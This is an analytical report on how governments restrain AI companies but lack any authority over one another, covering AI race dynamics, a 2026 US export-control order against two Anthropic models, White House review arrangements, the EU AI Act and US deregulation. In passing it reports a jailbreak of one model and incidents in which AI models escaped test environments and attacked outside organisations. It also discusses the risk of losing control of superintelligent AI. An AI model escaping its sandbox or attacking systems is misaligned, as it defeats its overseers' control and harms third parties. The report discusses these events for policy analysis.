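# Government power over AI firms and the absence of any authority over governments

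## What is the difference between restraining a firm and restraining a state?

Governments restrain companies through law, but they restrain one another by other means because no government has authority over the rest. Suppose the US government orders an American company to withdraw an AI model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The company can argue, appeal and lobby, but it must eventually obey or face a court. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a government order against its models in June 2026.) If the US government instead tells the Chinese government to withdraw a model built by a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government may refuse. The US can then protest, bargain, threaten or cut off supplies, and China can respond in kind, but there is no court with both authority over the two governments and officers to enforce its judgments.

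The difference matters because private companies build most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and some people want states to build them instead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. If law restrains AI companies, what would restrain such a program and its foreign rival?

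### Authority and power

A robber and a tax office can both make someone hand over money, but only the tax office claims a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes political power as the ability to get others to act as one wishes even when they do not want to, an ability that works entirely through threats and offers. Authority adds a right to command. Philosophers disagree about when that right is morally justified, but a comparison of firms with states can use a less demanding definition of authority, as a recognised right to give binding orders, backed by means of enforcing them.

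That definition excludes a regulator with a clear legal mandate but no inspectors, which lacks the means, and a large state that bullies a small one, which lacks the right. Export controls, which are legal bans or licence requirements on supplying goods, software or services to foreigners, illustrate the difference between restraining a firm and restraining a state. An American firm that ships banned chips to China breaks a law that binds it. The Chinese government has no duty to obey the American ban, so if it finds other suppliers or builds its own chips, it has only got round an obstacle.

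Authority also takes less effort to use than power. Most subjects of a working government comply because they, or at least the officials around them, regard its orders as binding, so the government needs force only against those who refuse. A state that wants something from another state has to make a new threat or offer each time.

### Sovereigns facing one another

A state differs from other bodies that give orders because it has sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines as "supreme authority within a territory." A police chief or a company executive also gives orders that people must follow, but under somebody else's law, whereas a sovereign has no superior within its territory. Sovereignty also bars foreigners from interfering in how the state governs, much as a no-trespassing law protects private property. Other states therefore usually owe it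 only non-interference, even though its own subjects may owe it obedience.

Sovereign states coexist in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. States still trade, form alliances and make peace under anarchy, so the word does not mean disorder. Not every state is sovereign over everything. Members of the European Union, for example, have handed it much of their trade policy.

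Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the classic account of how people would live with no common power over them. Hobbes argued that since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others, everyone would have grounds for distrust, and the reasonable response would be to master the others first. He called this condition war, even when nobody is fighting, for as long as everybody knows that the others are ready to fight. He doubted that individuals had ever lived this way all over the world, but he thought kings always had, standing "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours.

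Hobbes argued that rivalry between kings does not bring the misery that individuals would suffer without government, because each king protects the industry of his own subjects while he arms. People can therefore live with anarchy among states as long as ordinary life continues within their borders. His argument would offer much less reassurance about a technology that could escape the control of every government at once.

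Three centuries later the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory around anarchy. *Man, the State, and War* (Waltz 1959) sorted explanations of war into three "images" according to where they put the cause. The first blames human nature or particular leaders. The second blames the internal make-up of states, as Lenin did when he traced imperialism to capitalism. The third emphasises the system of states, in which each must rely on self-help, its own means of protecting itself or punishing a wrong. Waltz wrote in a 2001 preface that to expect states of any sort to stay reliably at peace under anarchy "would require the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them".

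Waltz wrote that wars occur because "there is nothing to prevent them". An essay on the academic website E-International Relations asks whether anarchy causes war or only permits it, and argues that Waltz examined the third image, his explanation of war by international anarchy, less critically than its competitors because he wanted to promote it. Schools of thought disagree about how much anarchy determines what states do. The distinction between causing and permitting matters for AI because, under anarchy, no higher authority has the right and the means to stop a state that has a reason to build a dangerous model, but anarchy itself is not a reason to build one.

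### The race

The reason most often given is competition. In an AI race, each developer fears that caution will let a rival get ahead. A careful developer tests a model before releasing it, for instance to find out whether it will help criminals or ignore its instructions, and this testing takes time and staff. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a pattern in which one developer announces a breakthrough and others rush out their own releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short. All of them can end up spending less on safety than they would like, while their relative positions stay much the same.

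*To regulate or not* (2019), an early mathematical model, represents the temptation to skip safety procedures with a few quantities. Reaching the prize takes *W* development steps. A developer that follows safety procedures bears a cost *c* and advances one step per round. A developer that ignores them avoids the cost and advances *s* steps per round, where *s* is greater than 1, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. If *W* is 30 and *s* is 1.5, the careless developer finishes in 20 rounds and the careful one in 30. In the model, the risk of a disaster falls on the careless developer alone. In a serious AI accident, outsiders would share the damage, which makes the temptation stronger because the developer bears only part of the loss.

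The prize may look larger to states than to firms, because some strategists believe that the first country to build AI far more capable than people could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race to build such AI might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind a rival. Hobbes described the same predicament when he wrote that a man who gives up his right to arm while others keep theirs only exposes himself to prey.

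Analysts disagree about whether states are already in such a race. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes intense competition between the United States and China for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Rendall and colleagues are doubtful, because they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that the US government has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to win. But they think China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is on, so even a mistaken fear of a rival's progress could start one.

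### The argument in four steps

A check, in what follows, is an actor able to slow or stop AI development against the developer's will. The worry about states can then be put as follows:

1. Developers that race one another cut safety work.
2. Firms that race have a government above them able to stop them.
3. States that race have nothing comparable above them.
4. So a race between states lacks a check that a race between firms has.

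Rendall and colleagues come close to this when they say that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is "challenging outside the bounds of the sovereign state". "Challenging" is weaker than "nothing comparable", and it matters a good deal which is right.

Premise 1 is true only if competition itself causes real developers to cut corners, though it need not do so every time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage it. Those forces may differ between firms and states. A company can lose customers or a lawsuit over a faulty model, but it is less clear what a secret military project would lose.

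There is little direct evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

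The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% ceiling chose unsafe development about as often as players facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result is less certain. In the fullest versions of the analysis, it was statistically significant when the researchers accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when they did not (p = 0.113).

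This fits the story of a race, but it cannot establish premise 1. Every player had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison, and the players were risking a setback of their own in a game. The experiment does suggest that each side's view of the other may sustain a race, and that giving reckless parties more to lose may restrain them less than one would expect. How far premise 1 carries over from companies to governments is part of the larger question of what changes when governments become the developers.

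**Premise 2** requires a government to have the legal power to order a firm to stop, enough knowledge of the firm's work to know when to give that order, and a way to enforce it. Chatham House accepts that the United States can regulate its AI companies at home if it chooses, but finds that governments in general lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to examine private models themselves. Governments also often leave the powers they do have unused. A government that believes it is racing a foreign rival has a reason to leave its own companies alone, so a race between states can weaken the check on firms without any change in the law.

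For a government to restrain a race between firms, all of the firms must also be under its authority. Washington can stop an American company and Beijing a Chinese one, but neither can give binding orders to both. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. To the extent that companies in different countries are racing one another, they are already partly racing under anarchy, and the contrast between firms and states is smaller than the premise suggests.

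**Premise 3** only needs to hold for the states that lead in AI, so it would still be true if some body could discipline a small country but not the United States or China. It also depends on what counts as "comparable". Chatham House judges that most international institutions lack the means to constrain states on AI and that the United Nations generally cannot override the will of sovereign nations on technology. Someone who doubts the premise could dispute this and argue that some authority over states exists. Or they could accept it and argue that something else constrains states in the same way, such as a treaty, a threat from a rival, a denial of chips, or a state's own courts, legislature and voters. Hobbes leaves room for the second reply. He thought promises bind through fear of the consequences of breaking them, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". A common power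 is one source of that fear, but whether rivals or citizens can also be a dependable source has to be settled case by case.

Step 4 follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 explains why it matters, because a missing check does little harm if the racers are careful anyway. The conclusion is only that one particular check is absent. Others may be present, and a race between states is not necessarily more dangerous overall. That would depend on how many racers there are, how cautious each one is and what they know about one another. A government that takes over AI development is still subject to whatever its own constitution can enforce, so moving from companies to states may remove the check entirely or only shift it to a different part of the same government.

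## What can a government do to an AI company?

Premise 2 is that firms in an AI race have a government above them that can stop them. The best evidence is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours. The department relied on a reading of export law that legal commentators doubt, and it learned of the supposed danger from another company. The European Union has clearer legal powers over AI companies but has moved far more slowly.

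### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Anyone who got round Fable 5's filters might therefore get a hacking tool that Anthropic had reserved for defenders.

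Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it took the findings to administration officials on the night of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

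The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic learned only by word of mouth that the jailbreak was the reason. Anonymous sources later cited a fear that a China-linked group might exploit it, but no official has confirmed this.

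Lutnick's order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, a customer's own software may pass requests to a model automatically, including requests from foreign staff.

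In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the order. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. But the company obeyed the order before arguing against it, as one would expect of a company facing an authority.

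It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had brought on the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Still, if Anthropic's tests are sound, the government withdrew a model over an ability that attackers could easily find in other models. Chatham House's worry that governments lack the expertise to examine private models applies here, since officials had known about the release and acted only when Amazon called.

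The ban ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security weaknesses itself, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious use it found.

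Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power for official testing. Some of this cooperation was already under way. But the government had been asking companies for early access on a voluntary basis, and a company whose main product is offline cannot easily decline.

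### Was the order lawful?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence from a particular company if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department does this by sending the company a private "is informed" letter. According to the legal journal Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

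Unlike a crate of chips, an AI model never reaches the customer. When a user in Toronto types a question, a computer run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners works out the answer, and only the answer crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this is an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

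Mayer Brown adds that the department took the same view of remote access in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. The military-intelligence regulation is also an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, because it concerns a short list of countries.

The department could reply that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay disputes this argument because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with much labour, reconstruct the human-readable source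 code from it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives had already asked the department what its legal authority was and whether it had followed the consultation procedure in the 2018 Act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

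Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began. The June order is strong evidence that the government can interrupt an AI company, but weaker evidence that it can stop one permanently. Few companies can leave their best product offline for the months or years such a case may take, so the government can use even a legally doubtful order to stop a model for long enough to win concessions. It would need a power that holds up in court to keep a model off the market for years if the company kept fighting.

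### Voluntary review and the request to OpenAI

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, on 2 June, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which takes a much softer approach. It invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order gives officials no power to block a model, and it expressly states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize compulsory licensing.

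The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Trump could not easily have gone further alone. A second article in Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block a president who tried to impose it without one. But the order leaves government departments' existing powers intact, so the Commerce Department could turn to export law ten days later without contradicting the text.

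Next, in late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period.

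On 26 June, OpenAI began previewing the strongest version of GPT-5.6 with roughly 20 partners whom the government had individually approved (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had by then spent weeks in talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and OpenAI said the government had given it a green light.

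No law obliged OpenAI to wait. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, although OpenAI also sells services to the Defense Department and may have wanted to stay on good terms with it. Either way, officials got what they wanted by asking, without having to voice the threat behind the request. Governments deal with one another in much the same way, but Washington could have followed a refusal from OpenAI with an order, which the company would have had to obey or fight in an American court.

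### Control over access and the unpublished framework

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations got early access to their most powerful models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now making that choice. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a repost of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But on 30 June Lutnick had said in a public post that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

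In early August the White House settled the details of the voluntary review in a framework it decided not to publish, so outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and a log of everyone who uses it. In September Axios reported that officials had not let company representatives scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were working largely from memory. The document included no procedure for reporting incidents to the public.

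In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal Lawfare in October, Adam Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In his earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner conceded that no single step created a licensing regime. He argued that the steps together did, because the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets the model early and when the public may have it.

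The label fits the few companies that build the leading closed models. They have seen what can happen to a developer that falls out with the government, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the June letter arrived. But an ordinary licensing law would state its criteria, apply to every developer and normally let rejected applicants appeal. The present arrangement depends on each company's guess about what officials would do if it refused. That may be enough to delay a release by two weeks, but it may not hold against a company with a lot of money at stake and good lawyers.

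Conner wants the government to keep the power. He thinks Congress should let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position the evening it shut Fable down, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

### The European Union and China

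The EU already has such a statute, the AI Act, which sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. It does not cover military AI. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, including the largest developers, the maximum is the 3% figure.

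The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against a leading developer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, partly to find out whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU.

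Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal investigations that month or delay them until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December the Commission had not opened them. A spokesperson said that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The investigations may face a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests inside the companies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already contested this reading of the Act in October. If the lawyers are right, the EU's power over AI products, though well designed, does not cover the kind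 of accident that prompted its first major case.

China requires companies to get official clearance before they release a model to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials have turned registration into licensing and can now veto which AI products Chinese citizens use and what those products may generate. The institute presents China as a warning against American pre-release review, so it has a reason to stress the system's harshest features. The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so internal research is largely exempt.

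The American and European instruments differ most in how fast they work and in what a company can do to contest them:

| Instrument | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | The Commerce Department sees a risk to national security | Hours: letter and shutdown on the same day | Access by foreign nationals, including the developer's own staff; not training as such | A lawsuit, probably slower than the commercial damage |
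| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The developer volunteers a model; the NSA director decides whether it qualifies | Up to 30 days | The period before release; closed models only, according to leaks | The order creates no rights enforceable in court, but a developer may decline |
| Request to stagger a release (GPT-5.6) | White House concern about hacking | Limited launch within days of the request; full release 13 days later | Release and choice of early customers | No formal procedure; the company can negotiate or refuse |
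| EU AI Act | Suspected breach of the Act's rules | Months: questions in October, no formal investigation by 6 December | Models on the EU market; lawyers dispute whether it covers internal testing | The EU's courts |

### Where the powers run out

Anthropic could obey the June order because it or its partners controlled the computers that ran Fable 5. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run those models. A government can punish people it catches using a banned set of weights, but it cannot get all the copies back. Any effective control over an open model therefore has to come before its release. But the American framework leaves open models out of the review and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

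Control over release also fails to prevent much dangerous activity. The models that attacked Hugging Face and the other organisations did so during tests, before there was any question of selling them. A developer could also train a hazardous model and keep it for its own research. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not bar American employees from using them or the company from training a successor. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions, so the government may see a model only after its developer has been using it for some time.

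This matters for premise 2 because a check, as defined earlier, must be able to slow or stop *development*. In the 2026 cases, governments delayed products, but none ordered a company to stop training a model. A legislature could create that power, and inspectors or police could enforce it at a private data centre. The Center for American Progress describes two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. So the premise is fairly secure as a claim about what governments could do to companies within their territory, but much less secure as a description of current law.

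The remaining limit on a government's power over AI companies is territorial. Lutnick was able to shut off Fable 5 for users worldwide with a letter because Anthropic is an American company with offices and executives in the United States. He had no comparable power over Moonshot AI, whose model could find the same flaws. The Commission can influence foreign developers by threatening their European sales. This threat is serious for a company that wants to stay in the market, because the Commission calculates fines on worldwide turnover. A developer with no customers or assets in Europe, such as a foreign ministry building a model for its own use, would have little reason to answer the Commission's letters.

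## Why do governments often leave those powers unused?

A government that can stop a company may prefer to leave it alone. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in early 2025. He then spent much of that year and early 2026 keeping the federal government away from the industry and trying to stop US states from regulating it, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The June order against Anthropic interrupted that policy, but by the end of September Trump was telling AI companies to police themselves.

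Premise 2 therefore requires a government that is both able and willing to stop a race between firms. Its willingness depends partly on its fear of rival states, the companies' influence over it, and whether those companies could move their business elsewhere.

### The fear of falling behind

American officials often defend light regulation by pointing to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from officials and companies. Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That July the White House published an AI Action Plan to dismantle regulatory barriers. Trump wrote in the plan that technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power"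 (GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*).

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that states are rivals, but he thinks deregulation would make them more secure only if a technological lead lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and a faster, less regulated industry leaves the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions.

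Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Giving up safeguards for such a brief advantage is a poor bargain. But a narrow gap can also be a reason to hurry. A country that is only a few months ahead would lose its lead if it delayed by a few months, and an official who expects the winner to dominate the rest will not accept that. Abiri's figure is a good argument against deregulation only if the race won't end with one country dominating the others.

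His evidence that regulation costs little is mostly indirect. He writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules and that investors prefer legal certainty. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding is little evidence of what the stricter proposals for AI would cost, because they would make a developer wait or stop, whereas a car maker can keep selling cars while it redesigns an engine to meet a new rule.

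The third assumption looks the weakest. Abiri argues that unregulated AI would soon worsen cyberattacks and misinformation, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually leave states with systems they cannot control. Because the country that deregulated would suffer these harms along with its rival, he concludes that countries can come out ahead only by refusing to compete in this way.

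This conclusion holds only if a state gains from regulating even when its rival does not regulate. It probably would gain where the harm comes from its own companies' products, such as a model that helps local criminals. It would gain much less from regulating to prevent the loss of control over a very powerful system, because a reckless rival could cause the same disaster. A government could understand that danger and still not regulate, because regulating alone would add little safety. Better arguments might correct a mistaken belief in deregulation, but they would not change this incentive.

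Rivalry does not always prevent regulation, since China and the EU both regulate AI companies. But their rules leave much internal research unregulated, which is where a race to build more capable models would mostly take place.

### The campaign against US states' laws

The argument that regulation helps rival countries has had its most visible effect in the campaign to stop US states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that without it, the United States would lose the AI race to China. Congress did not enact the ban, but Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans circulated new language that November.

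Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a US state's law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Trump tried to get a similar result without a new statute. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging states' AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic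 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the decision, although they may not have been the only reason.

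The matter is now before Congress, where the main bill is the Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden US states' laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate those who use AI, and enforce laws that apply to every business.

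On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum, so that US states could keep any rules that were more protective. Somebody would still have to decide which state rules qualify. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differences between US states to survive the change of majority, though they think a federal standard may come too.

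Unlike sovereign states, US states have an authority above them, the federal government. The people running it have mostly tried to remove restraints on AI companies, partly because they fear a foreign rival. An authority over sovereign states could do the same, so its existence alone would not guarantee a check.

### What companies bring to the table

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. It can produce weak rules, or strict ones if large companies welcome requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

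A leaked bill shows how lobbying can affect the details of regulation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the Frontier Act and argued that it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. Anthropic publicly supports regulation more than most of its competitors do, so if Hashim is right, a company's general support for regulation is a poor guide to the text it wants. However, lawmakers have not enacted the draft, and many safety advocates attacked it as soon as it appeared, so it is evidence only that Anthropic tried to influence the law.

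The influence of campaign money is harder to assess. A company can help elect candidates who already dislike regulation, without changing any legislator's mind, so a donation and a vote in the company's favor do not show that one caused the other.

Companies also know things that officials do not. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told *Politico* in June that the government had hired none of the experts it needed to judge new models, and he called its approvals "almost vibes-based". Khan served in an administration of the other party, but the government did learn of the problem with Fable 5 from Amazon. Officials who depend on companies for information may hesitate to act, or act clumsily when a company warns them about a competitor or business partner.

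### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control and audit:

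1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone else and make sure the company acts on them.

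The chain of reports ends with the company's own board. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and promised to meet regularly to set standards in the meantime.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company that breaks its promise faces no fine, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law later.

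The administration wanted much the same thing as the companies, which will be writing the standards for their own conduct. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said on the day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. He had taken a similar line in Paris nineteen months earlier. When officials and companies already agree, an outsider can hardly tell who has persuaded whom, so it is hard to say whether this is capture.

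### Moving to a more lenient country

A government may also hold back because strict rules could drive companies abroad. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a contest on two levels, in which governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, while companies look for the most favourable rules and sometimes try to capture the people who write them. This creates a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to wherever the rules are weakest, and fragmentation, in which it faces different and perhaps incompatible rules in every market.

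The EU limits regulatory arbitrage by applying its AI Act to foreign developers too. If every large economy applied its own rules this way, regulation would fragment. Lancieri and colleagues expect groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, but also expect the high stakes and differing interests to push states towards isolationism. They base this forecast on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, rather than on evidence of AI companies moving.

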